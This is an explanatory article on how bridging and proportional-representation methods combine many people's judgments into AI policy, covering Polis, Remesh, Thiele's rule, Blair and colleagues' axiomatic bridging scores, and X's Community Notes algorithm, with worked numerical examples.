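# Bridging and Proportional Representation as Ways of Combining Human Judgments for AI

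## Combining many people's judgments into one AI policy

Bridging and proportional representation are two goals for combining many people's judgments into one decision. A bridging method favors options that people approve despite their other disagreements. A proportional method gives each group of like-minded people influence in proportion to its size. The term "bridging" comes from work on social media feeds, and proportional representation comes from parliamentary elections. Researchers now apply both to the behavior of AI systems, mainly chatbots built on large language models.

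Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback, which combines people's judgments whether or not anyone plans it. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators hold conflicting values, giving each response a single score resolves the conflict for everyone. They also identify the voting rule that this statistical technique produces as a by-product. With unlimited comparisons and no constraints on scoring, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority verdict, the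 ranking instead follows the number of head-to-head contests that each response wins.

### Voting on statements

People can also vote on the principles themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers supplied some initial examples, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and a statement that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might offend.

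Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a written principle could not meet, which left 275 statements. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' approval rates, and they kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They trained one model on the public's list and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics, though the team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its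 list.

A few terms describe this case and most others. A *statement* is a short text that people approve or disapprove, such as a proposed principle for an AI. An *approval vote* is one person's yes to one statement, and people can approve as many statements as they like. A *slate* is a set of *k* statements chosen together. A *group* is a set of participants. Organizers may define the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project, or an algorithm may find them from the votes, as it did here. An *aggregation objective* is a standard for judging results, and a *rule* is a procedure that computes a result from the votes. Several rules can serve the same objective.

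The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In the simplest model, every cell is full and anything short of approval counts as disapproval. In practice, most cells are empty because few people read hundreds of statements.

The result depends on other choices besides the rule, including who votes, how long the slate is and which statements moderators remove. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about safety limits, arguing that researchers should report what a limit excludes, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It also treats population weighting, consensus-seeking and protection of the worst-off as competing normative priorities, and predictive accuracy alone cannot determine which to choose.

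Public votes of this kind are still experiments. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it is 79 pages long, whereas the 2023 version was a short set of principles. A commentator in *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* was surprised that it had no mechanism for public input, given the company's earlier experiment.

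### A list, a single answer or a distribution

The 2023 vote produced a list. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this sort of task as an election with several winners, in which values are the candidates and the chosen subset is the constitution. A list can include some statements from one group and some from another. But principles on a list can conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, so a group whose statement makes the list has no guarantee that the statement will decide any given response.

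Other decisions end in a single answer. A chatbot needs a default for handling requests for, say, erotic fiction, and a single default applies to everyone. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of contentious prompts. The company compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. It made some changes based on the disagreements, all to one set of defaults. It also conceded that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone", and left offering several defaults to future work.

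The result can also be a distribution of answers across conversations. A language model already works this way in a technical sense, since it assigns probabilities to many possible responses to each prompt. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a toy case in which 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the raters vote separately on every prompt, the majority wins every time and the model learns never to use an emoji. A rule that accounts for how well earlier decisions matched each rater's preferences would recommend emojis on about 40% of prompts. This requires knowing which rater gave each judgment, so Peters calls for datasets that record it.

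### Where the two objectives come from

The proportional rules were developed for elections in the 1890s. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson, 2016) traces them to a defect in the Block Vote, in which each voter names as many candidates as there are seats and the candidates with the most votes win. As political parties organized in late nineteenth-century Sweden, it became clear that this method tends to give every seat to the largest party. Edvard Phragmén in 1894 and Thorvald Thiele in 1895 proposed new ways to count the same kind of ballot so that minorities would win seats too.

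Neither of them wanted voters to choose between party lists. Voters at the time often combined candidates from different parties, and both methods let them keep doing so. If every voter backs a straight party list, both methods give the same result as D'Hondt's method, a standard formula for sharing out seats among parties. The methods are therefore suitable for statements about AI, where there are no parties and the rule can use only which statements each person approves. Formal study of such rules picked up around 2015. The usual requirement, as Peters puts it, is that every cohesive group must obtain a benefit at least proportional to its size.

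The term "bridging-based ranking" dates from 2022. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that feeds that rank posts by how likely a user is to react to them reward people for being divisive, and proposed instead rewarding content "that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences". Ovadya cites examples of the practice already in use: Polis, which Taiwan had used in making policy; Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations had used in Libya; and Twitter's Birdwatch, which rated fact-checking notes partly by whether people with different perspectives found them helpful.

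Bridging has spread from feeds to anything that people can rank. ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* applies the term to policy proposals, survey responses and candidates for office. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of bridging to draft guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The process involved more than 1,500 members of the US public, took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

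The requirements of bridging are less settled than those of proportionality. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe these platforms as relying on a "bridging hypothesis" that a statement represents a population if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. This hypothesis does not specify how to measure dissimilarity or how much endorsement is enough. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, observe that bridging still lacked a fully rigorous definition even though platforms had implemented it in several ways. For instance, Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, while Remesh takes the lowest rate.

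### One hundred people and five places

When people agree, the choice of objective hardly matters. If everyone approves the same five statements and nothing else, any sensible rule will select those five. Huang and colleagues found fairly close to this kind of agreement in their vote. When they multiplied the two groups' approval rates for each statement, the median score was 0.70 out of a possible 1. On contested questions, different objectives can select different statements, as a small invented example shows.

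Suppose that 100 people vote, 60 of them in camp A and 40 in camp B, and that the slate has five places. There are fifteen statements:

- Five a-statements, which everyone in camp A approves and nobody in camp B does.
- Five b-statements, which everyone in camp B approves and nobody in camp A does.
- Five c-statements, each of which has the approval of the same 50 people, 30 from camp A and 20 from camp B.

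If we count approvals, each a-statement gets 60, each c-statement 50 and each b-statement 40. The five a-statements fill the slate and camp B gets nothing, as small parties did under the Block Vote.

Multiplying the camps' approval rates reverses this result. An a-statement has a rate of 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B, so it scores 0, as does a b-statement. Half of each camp approves a c-statement, which scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so c-statements take all five places. Taking the lower of the two rates, as Remesh does, produces the same slate, because each c-statement scores 0.5 and every other statement scores 0.

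For a proportional result, take Thiele's rule, which counts the first statement on the slate that a person approves as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the slate with the highest total. Suppose the slate already holds three a-statements and one b-statement. A fourth a-statement would add 60 × 1/4 = 15 points. A c-statement would add 17.5, because for its 30 supporters in camp A it would be a fourth approved statement and for its 20 supporters in camp B a second. Another b-statement would add 40 × 1/2 = 20. The best slate overall is three a and two b, with 170 points, which matches the 60/40 split exactly. (Phragmén's rule can reach this slate too, but it runs into a tie at the fourth place, and one way of breaking the tie puts a c-statement on the slate instead of the second b.)

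| Rule | Slate | Approved statements per person in camp A | Approved statements per person in camp B | People with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting approvals | five a | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Multiplying approval rates | five c | 5 for 30 people, 0 for the other 30 | 5 for 20 people, 0 for the other 20 | 50 |
| Thiele's rule | three a, two b | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The bridging slate leaves 50 people with nothing they approve, compared with 40 under plain counting. The 50 are half of each camp, so neither camp as a whole has lost to the other, but that may be little comfort to them. The proportional slate gives everyone at least one statement they approve, but none of its statements has any support in both camps, and each person in camp B has to live with three that they disapprove of.

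The coverage is poor partly because the multiplied score is calculated separately for each statement. Suppose one half of each camp supported some of the c-statements and the other half supported the rest. Each would still score 0.25 and the same five would win, but all 100 people would now approve something on the slate. The score depends only on approval rates within the camps, so it doesn't reflect whether the same people support several of the winners. Thiele's rule takes this into account, since the value a statement adds depends on how many of the statements already chosen its supporters approve.

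*Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proportionality from diversity, which it measures by the number of people who approve at least one member of the slate. A slate of one a-statement and four b-statements would score perfectly on diversity, because all 100 people would approve at least one statement, but it would give four of the five places to the smaller camp.

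If there is room for only one statement, multiplying selects a c-statement and counting approvals selects an a-statement. Thiele's and Phragmén's rules also select an a-statement, because they reduce to counting approvals when there is only one place, so they no longer protect camp B. Varying the AI's answers across conversations would restore that protection in another form, with answers in the spirit of the a-statements 60% of the time and the b-statements 40% of the time, but each conversation would still follow one camp or the other.

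## Bridging scores based on groups: Polis and Remesh

Polis finds groups in the votes and multiplies a statement's approval rates across them. The result is called group-informed (or group-aware) consensus. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group, called minimum group approval, and the organizers usually name the groups in advance.

### From votes to groups to a score

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform's procedure. In the table of votes, "agree" is +1, "disagree" is −1 and "pass" is 0. Many cells are empty. Across the 119 Polis conversations collected in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), the median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements but only 32.5 votes per participant. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that statement received, and it drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

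Each remaining participant is now a row of perhaps a hundred numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing such data, finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who voted on few statements would bunch up near the center, because their rows consist mostly of averages. Polis therefore multiplies each person's distance from the center by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center as they would otherwise be. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc" and concede that it rests on assumptions that Polis violates by choosing which statements to show people first.

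Polis then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the points on the map into K clusters, which are the opinion groups. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster center, moves the centers, and repeats. Polis tries every K from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own cluster with how far they are from the others.

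The approval rate of a statement in a group is (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of all votes), and the statement's score is the product of these rates over all groups. The added 1 and 2 pull rates based on few votes toward one half. Three agree votes out of three give a rate of 4/5, and no votes give 1/2. A pass lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does. The score is calculated from real votes only, so the filled-in averages affect it only by helping to determine who is in which group.

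The product is high only when every group tends to agree, which Small and colleagues present as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. Their main example is a 2015 conversation in Taiwan about regulating Uber, with 1,238 participants and 98 statements after filtering. The participants fell into one group that favored Uber and another that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber drivers were safer, but both supported liability insurance and wanted the government to bring taxis up to Uber's quality of service. The map's first direction captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2%. A disagreement that lay wholly in the remaining variation, more than 70% of the total, could not have affected how participants were grouped.

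### The least favorable group

Remesh asks participants open questions and has them vote on a sample of one another's answers. A statistical model then predicts the votes they did not cast. Unlike Polis's averages, these predictions count directly toward the approval rates. Konya, Schirch and colleagues compare the minimum approval rate across groups to the egalitarian standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by its worst-off member, though here the members are groups.

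They measured support for their AI assistant guidelines in 19 overlapping groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, each with at least 100 participants. In votes on the finished guidelines, those on medical advice had 75% support overall and 70% in the least favorable groups. The figures were 81% and 75% for wars and conflicts, and 78% and 72% for vaccine information, where support was lowest among Republicans. The team had also used the minimum across groups earlier, to pick the participants' answers from which GPT-4 drafted the clauses.

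Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used the same measure with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They expected unequal numbers from each side but wanted the sides to have equal influence, which a minimum over groups provides. At least 84% of participants on each side supported each of the final joint statements. But the team found that when the groups also included divisions by age, gender and religiosity, low approval from a single subgroup could eliminate a statement that bridged the main conflict, and that low approval may be a mistaken prediction. They therefore added a second set of statements chosen by the Community Notes method, which uses matrix factorization and needs no named groups.

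### Sixty approvers, two verdicts

The product and the minimum can give different results even when the groups are the same. Blair and colleagues show this with a group of 70 people and a group of 30, asking which split of 60 approvals for a statement between the two groups is the most bridging.

| Approvers in each group | Rate in the group of 70 | Rate in the group of 30 | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
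|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 and 30 | 3/7 (about 0.43) | 1.00 | 3/7 (about 0.43) | 3/7 (about 0.43) |

For a given total number of approvers, the minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The product is highest when both groups have the same number of approvers, because group sizes are fixed and so maximizing the product of the rates also maximizes the product of the head counts. For example, 30 × 30 = 900, but 42 × 18 = 756. The 900 is the number of pairs of people, one from each group, who both approve the statement. Blair and colleagues call Polis's idea "connectivity" for this reason, and Remesh's "proportionality".

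That second label means that a statement's approvers are spread over the groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, so every group approves it at the same rate. It does not entitle the group of 30 to any places on a slate. If all ten statements on a slate had the 42/18 split, each would be perfectly "proportional" in this sense, but the slate might contain none of the statements that the smaller group cares about most.

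With two groups, the choice between the minimum and the product may not matter very often. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from four Polis datasets by the minimum and found that it closely tracked the product. The two formulas can differ more with five groups. A statement with 70% approval in all five has a product of 0.17, while one with 90% in four groups and 60% in the fifth has a product of 0.39. The minimum reverses that order, with scores of 0.70 and 0.60, because it depends only on the group with the lowest approval.

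### A small group counts as much as a large one

Neither score accounts for group size. Suppose a population of 100 splits into groups of 95 and 5 and votes on two statements. In the large group, 90 people approve the first statement and 48 approve the second. In the small group, one person approves the first and three approve the second. The second statement wins under both formulas, with a product of 0.30 against 0.19 and a minimum of 0.51 against 0.20, although 51 people approve it and 91 approve the first. Polis's smoothing narrows the gap but does not reverse the order. One vote changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points in the small group and by about one in the large group.

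This result is intended in a negotiation between two peoples, because an agreement fails if one side rejects it, however large the other side is. It is harder to defend when an algorithm finds the groups. Nobody decided that five people who vote alike should have as much say over a chatbot as the other 95, and a different clustering might have merged them into the large group.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues criticize their own measure on this point, noting that it ignores the size of groups and that the least agreeable one dominates it completely. They propose a weighted average of the groups' approval rates instead, in which the weight of group j is

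exp(α(b − aⱼ)) · sⱼ^β

Here aⱼ is the group's approval rate, sⱼ its share of the population and b the lowest approval rate of any group. The parameter α sets how much extra weight goes to groups with low approval, and β sets how much a group's size matters. With α = 0 and β = 1, the result is overall approval if the groups do not overlap. With β = 0 and a very large α, it is the minimum. Setting β to 1/2 is a compromise under which a group four times as large gets twice the weight. They do not recommend particular values and regard the choice as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

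### Dissent inside a group

An approval rate also doesn't show who dissents. Suppose the same 15 people in a group of 70 reject every winning statement, while the other 55 approve every one. The group's approval rate is 79% each time, which is a good score. If the algorithm had put those 15 in their own group, the minimum approval rate across groups would have been zero for every winning statement.

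*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that a statement can count as bridging, and so as "representative" of everyone, when it evidently is not. *Prosocial Media* (2025), by Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, makes the related, more general point that people belong to several intersecting communities, each internally diverse. No single division into two or five groups can capture all of this. There is also some evidence that participants notice the problem. In a randomized trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by Polis's. However, a Polis summary contains more than the top bridging statements, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the bridging score.

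### Who draws the groups

So these bridging scores depend heavily on how participants are divided into groups. *Opinion Groups*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, states that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find, though predictable and easy to interpret.

Gelauff's records show that the groups Polis reports depend partly on the software. Polis always reports between two and five groups, and it reported two in about 75% of conversations. Because the minimum is two, it divides even a population with no real division. Polis also updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations.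 It was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data at all.

Redrawing the groups can change individual scores substantially. Blair and colleagues took a Polis conversation with 371 statements for which they had the official scores, and they reproduced those scores exactly when they used Polis's own groups. They also clustered the participants themselves, imitating the Polis method as closely as they could but in a single pass. The overall ranking remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.93), but at least one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

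Polis also chooses which statement each participant sees next, and its formula favors statements that people have agreed with. According to Gelauff, a statement with ten agree votes has 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one with ten disagree votes. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. Unpopular statements therefore tend to collect fewer votes, which makes their approval rates less certain. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

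Naming the groups in advance avoids the instability of clustering, but it lets the organizers decide which divisions count. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) finds it striking that research on online deliberation has almost entirely neglected the question of which algorithms should run it.

### Averaging over every divide

Blair and colleagues propose to do without a fixed set of groups. Every statement already divides people into those who approve it and those who don't. To score a statement x, they take a statement y from the conversation, find x's approval rate among the people who approve y and among the people who do not, and combine the two rates into one number. They do this for every y and take the average:

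B(x) = (1/m) · Σ b(a₁, a₂; w)

The sum runs over all m statements y, where w is the share of people who approve y, a₁ is the approval rate of x among them, and a₂ is the approval rate of x among everyone else. The function b combines the two approval rates, and could be Polis's product or Remesh's minimum.

In one of their examples, six people vote on two statements. Persons 1 to 4 approve x, and persons 1 and 5 approve y. One of y's two approvers also approves x, as do three of the other four people, so the approval rates for x are 1/2 and 3/4. Their product is 3/8 and their minimum is 1/2. In a real conversation with 100 statements, the score would average 100 such numbers. The 15 steady dissenters from the earlier example would now affect the score whenever a statement separated them from the rest of their group.

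Blair and colleagues prove that averages of this kind are the only scores that meet three requirements, or axioms:

- It makes no difference which person cast which ballot.
- Copying every voter the same number of times leaves the score unchanged.
- If the same people vote on two separate sets of statements, a statement's score against the combined set is the average of its scores against each, weighted by the number of statements in each.

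The first two are hard to object to. The third shapes the method most, and it has a drawback. Each statement counts as one divide, so ten rewordings of the same complaint count as ten. The method therefore no longer depends on how the groups are drawn, but it does depend on which statements people happen to submit and moderators let through. Blair and colleagues think the statements will usually be a fair guide to the divisions in a population, because contentious issues attract more of them. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic remarks, though a person or a language model would have to judge which statements those are.

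### Two ways to combine the rates

The first of their two formulas for b follows Polis's idea of connectivity. They call it pairwise disagreement:

b = 4 · (w·a₁) · ((1 − w)·a₂)

The first bracket is the share of all participants who approve both x and y, and the second is the share who approve x but not y. Multiplying them counts the pairs of x's approvers whom y divides, and the 4 makes the highest possible value 1. (The same idea of counting connected pairs can be applied to a whole slate.)

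Up to a constant factor, this is the only formula that meets three further requirements. First, for any fixed division of the population, the formula must rank statements in the same order as Polis's product. Second, when both groups approve at the same rate, halving that rate must cut the score to a quarter. Third, the score must depend on how many approvers each group contains, not on how the disapprovers are distributed. Polis's score fails the third requirement. It gives a statement with 30 approvers in each group 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Pairwise disagreement gives 0.36 in both cases.

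Blair and colleagues show that the full score equals, up to a constant, a simpler sum over all pairs of people who approve x, in which each pair contributes the fraction of all statements on which the two vote differently. The score also equals, up to a constant, the average disagreement among x's approvers multiplied by the square of x's approval rate, so popularity counts for a lot. If one statement has 60% approval and another has 30%, the second can win only if its approvers disagree with one another more than four times as much as the first's do. A variant called harmonic pairwise disagreement uses the approval rate without squaring it, which reduces the required ratio to two.

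The second formula, the p-mean, follows Remesh's idea of equal rates:

b = (w·a₁ᵖ + (1 − w)·a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

The parameter p can be any number up to 1, with limiting formulas at p = 0 and p = −∞. At p = 1 the formula gives overall approval, regardless of which group the approvers come from. As p falls, the lower of the two rates matters more, and at p = −∞ the score equals that rate, which is Remesh's minimum. In the 70/30 example, the 42/18 split scores 0.60 at every value of p. The 30/30 split scores 0.60 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 0, 0.52 at p = −1 and 0.43 at p = −∞.

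Three requirements lead to this family of formulas, again up to a constant: each group must contribute separately, with a weight equal to its size; doubling both approval rates must double the score; and for a given number of approvers, the score must be highest when the rates are equal. Group size therefore affects the score for every value of p except −∞, where the problem with small groups returns in a milder form. If only two people in 100 reject statement y, they form one side of a divide, and the minimum gives their view of x as much weight as that of the other 98. Averaging over many statements dilutes the effect. It hardly arises in pairwise disagreement, because the factor 4·w·(1 − w) is 1 for an even divide and only 0.08 for a divide of 98 to 2.

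Neither formula distinguishes a population of two hostile camps from one of many people with scattered opinions. Blair and colleagues point out that pairs of voters disagree in both cases, and that telling the cases apart would require a different measure of distance between people.

### Tests on real votes

In their experiments, Blair and colleagues compared pairwise disagreement, the p-mean (at p = −∞) and Polis's group-informed consensus. They first used approval ballots from studies of the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections, in which 2,597 and 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. No votes are missing from these data, so any difference between the rankings comes from the scores.

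In 2002 the measures gave fairly similar results. The p-mean and the Polis score both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval, while pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval from a less varied set of supporters. The results differed much more in 2007. The p-mean and pairwise disagreement both ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, first, but the Polis score ranked him 11th of 12. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although she had a lower approval rate and less varied supporters than Bayrou.

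Blair and colleagues attribute Bayrou's low rank to the particular clustering. They do not trace the mechanism, but it seems likely that the algorithm grouped voters partly by whether they approved Bayrou. Nearly half of them did, so his approvals account for a lot of the variation in the ballots, which principal component analysis is designed to capture. One group would then have a very low approval rate for him, making his product much lower. If so, statements on Polis that are both popular and contested could score low for the same reason. However, this result comes from a single election, and the three scores mostly agreed on three smaller datasets with 60 to 82 voters.

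In the next experiment, Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data and checked how well each score preserved its original ranking. When votes were missing at random, both new measures preserved their rankings well, while the Polis score did worse once fewer than half the votes remained. When they instead simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis score's ranking at low rates of observation was negatively correlated with its ranking from the full data. Low rates are normal in practice, with a median of 15.5% for the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data. Blair and colleagues suspect that the clustering step is responsible, since an error there affects every statement at once. The test measures stability, however, and a stable score could still be a poor measure of bridging. They also prove that the new scores can be estimated accurately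 from partial votes given enough participants, though they acknowledge that the number needed for this guarantee may be more than current platforms can attract.

Finally, they scored a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 voters cast 15.7% of the possible votes on 54 statements. Each score ranked a different statement first. The top statement by pairwise disagreement, with 72% approval, said that something must be done about income inequality and that the wage measure was a good if imperfect start. The top statement by the p-mean, with 63%, said that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. The top statement by the Polis score, with 59%, expressed a worry that higher prices would lead customers to spend less and go out less. The p-mean's top statement also had a more varied set of approvers than the Polis score's. But there is no complete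 set of votes to check against, and both the software and the participants influenced which votes were missing, so Blair and colleagues present this comparison as purely descriptive.

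## Bridging without named groups: the Community Notes algorithm

Community Notes is the fact-checking program of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The algorithm places every rater on a continuous scale using only past ratings, whereas Polis and Remesh compare approval rates between groups. Twitter, as X was then called, launched the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which Meta has since adopted for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

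### The four terms

The algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings on the platform.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, since some people rate most things helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.
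- i_n, the note's intercept, is the helpfulness that the other terms leave unexplained.

This is matrix factorization, a standard technique for recommending films. A film service uses the whole prediction to determine what each subscriber will like. Community Notes estimates the viewpoint term so that it can exclude it from the note's score, which is i_n alone.

For example, suppose that μ + i_u is 0.4 for every rater and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Four notes have 20 ratings each.

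| Note | Ratings from the +1 side | Ratings from the −1 side | Share helpful | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 10 helpful | 10 not helpful | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 18 helpful | 2 not helpful | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 20 helpful | none | 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For note B, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. The same numbers fit note C, so a note with 90% support scores no higher than one with 50%. Head counts matter as little here as in the Polis and Remesh scores.

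Nobody on the −1 side has rated Note D, so any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.6 would fit its ratings perfectly, including an i_n of 0.6. Another part of the method determines the pair.

### Penalties and the publication threshold

The algorithm looks for the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values (regularization). The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the total penalty for reaching 0.6 on note D is smallest when f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.1. Equal penalties would have given 0.3 each. The algorithm therefore attributes one-sided support mostly to viewpoint until people on the other side also rate the note helpful.

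The penalty also makes the score depend on the number of ratings, which the table ignores. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it currently works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting the other terms. For note A, r̄ is 0.6, so the note would score 0.32 with 10 ratings and 0.41 with 20.

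To publish a note, the core model requires i_n to be at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022. It now also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and sets some further minimums. Note A would reach the i_n threshold with 18 ratings, while a slightly less popular note with an r̄ of 0.45 would need 72.

Oddly, the formula can lower a note's score when someone rates it helpful. Suppose note A has just crossed the threshold with 18 ratings. A very lenient rater with a neutral viewpoint, whose usual rating is 0.7, then rates it helpful. That adds only 0.3 to the total, and the score falls from 0.400 to 0.397. Laprevotte points out that a supporting rating counts against a note whenever it exceeds the rater's usual level by less than 0.40.

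The meaning of i_n also depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. If we add 0.2 to every rater's viewpoint and subtract 0.2 × f_n from every note's intercept, the predictions stay the same, but the score of a note with an f_n of 0.5 falls by 0.1. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so in practice the penalties determine the choice between them.

### Coverage and delay

X publishes few of the notes that people write. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% needed more ratings. The rate has been slightly higher since then, with X publishing 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X has also added scoring models alongside the core one, including one that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

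Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. People still rate the notes, so ratings are now the scarce resource.

Laprevotte estimated how many notes lack only enough ratings to be published. In a reconstruction of the core model, 529,847 unpublished notes met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had an r̄ above 0.40, so they would eventually pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Many won't get enough further ratings to pass, since 68.8% of the notes in this set that were at least 180 days old had received none from established raters after their third day.

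X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, whose opinions are less affected by what their feeds contain. Laprevotte proposed publishing a note when its support is at least as strong on eight measures as that of five notes X had already published. This rule added 35,945 notes. The random raters found them helpful 85.8% of the time, somewhat less than the 90.8% for X's published notes overall. So X's threshold holds back many notes that people would find useful.

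The shortage of ratings affects small language communities most. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek-script notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek-script rate was 11.7%.

Waiting for ratings also delays notes. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a nonprofit's submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. ISD is also concerned that people might trust the program less if notes appeared more often, so it may be unable to both take on controversial subjects and keep broad trust.

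### Notes that disappear

X keeps recalculating a note's score after publishing it, and the note can lose its helpful status during the first two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to lose it.

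Some of these losses could be corrections, since more ratings should give a better estimate. But Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's history with that of the note's writer, and found that publication brought a surge of ratings in which people who leaned the same way as the writer became more supportive and people with opposing views became more negative. Their simulations suggest that the negative ratings from opponents account for a substantial part of the losses. This shift in ratings also weakens the estimate of 178,783 waiting notes, which assumes that later ratings will resemble earlier ones. X has since introduced a holding period to collect more ratings before a note's status changes.

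### A second line of division

Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single viewpoint number because adding a second only lowered the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. They had just 3,261 raters at the time and expected to add more viewpoint numbers as the program grew. The program now has more than a million raters, but each of X's scoring models still uses one viewpoint number per rater.

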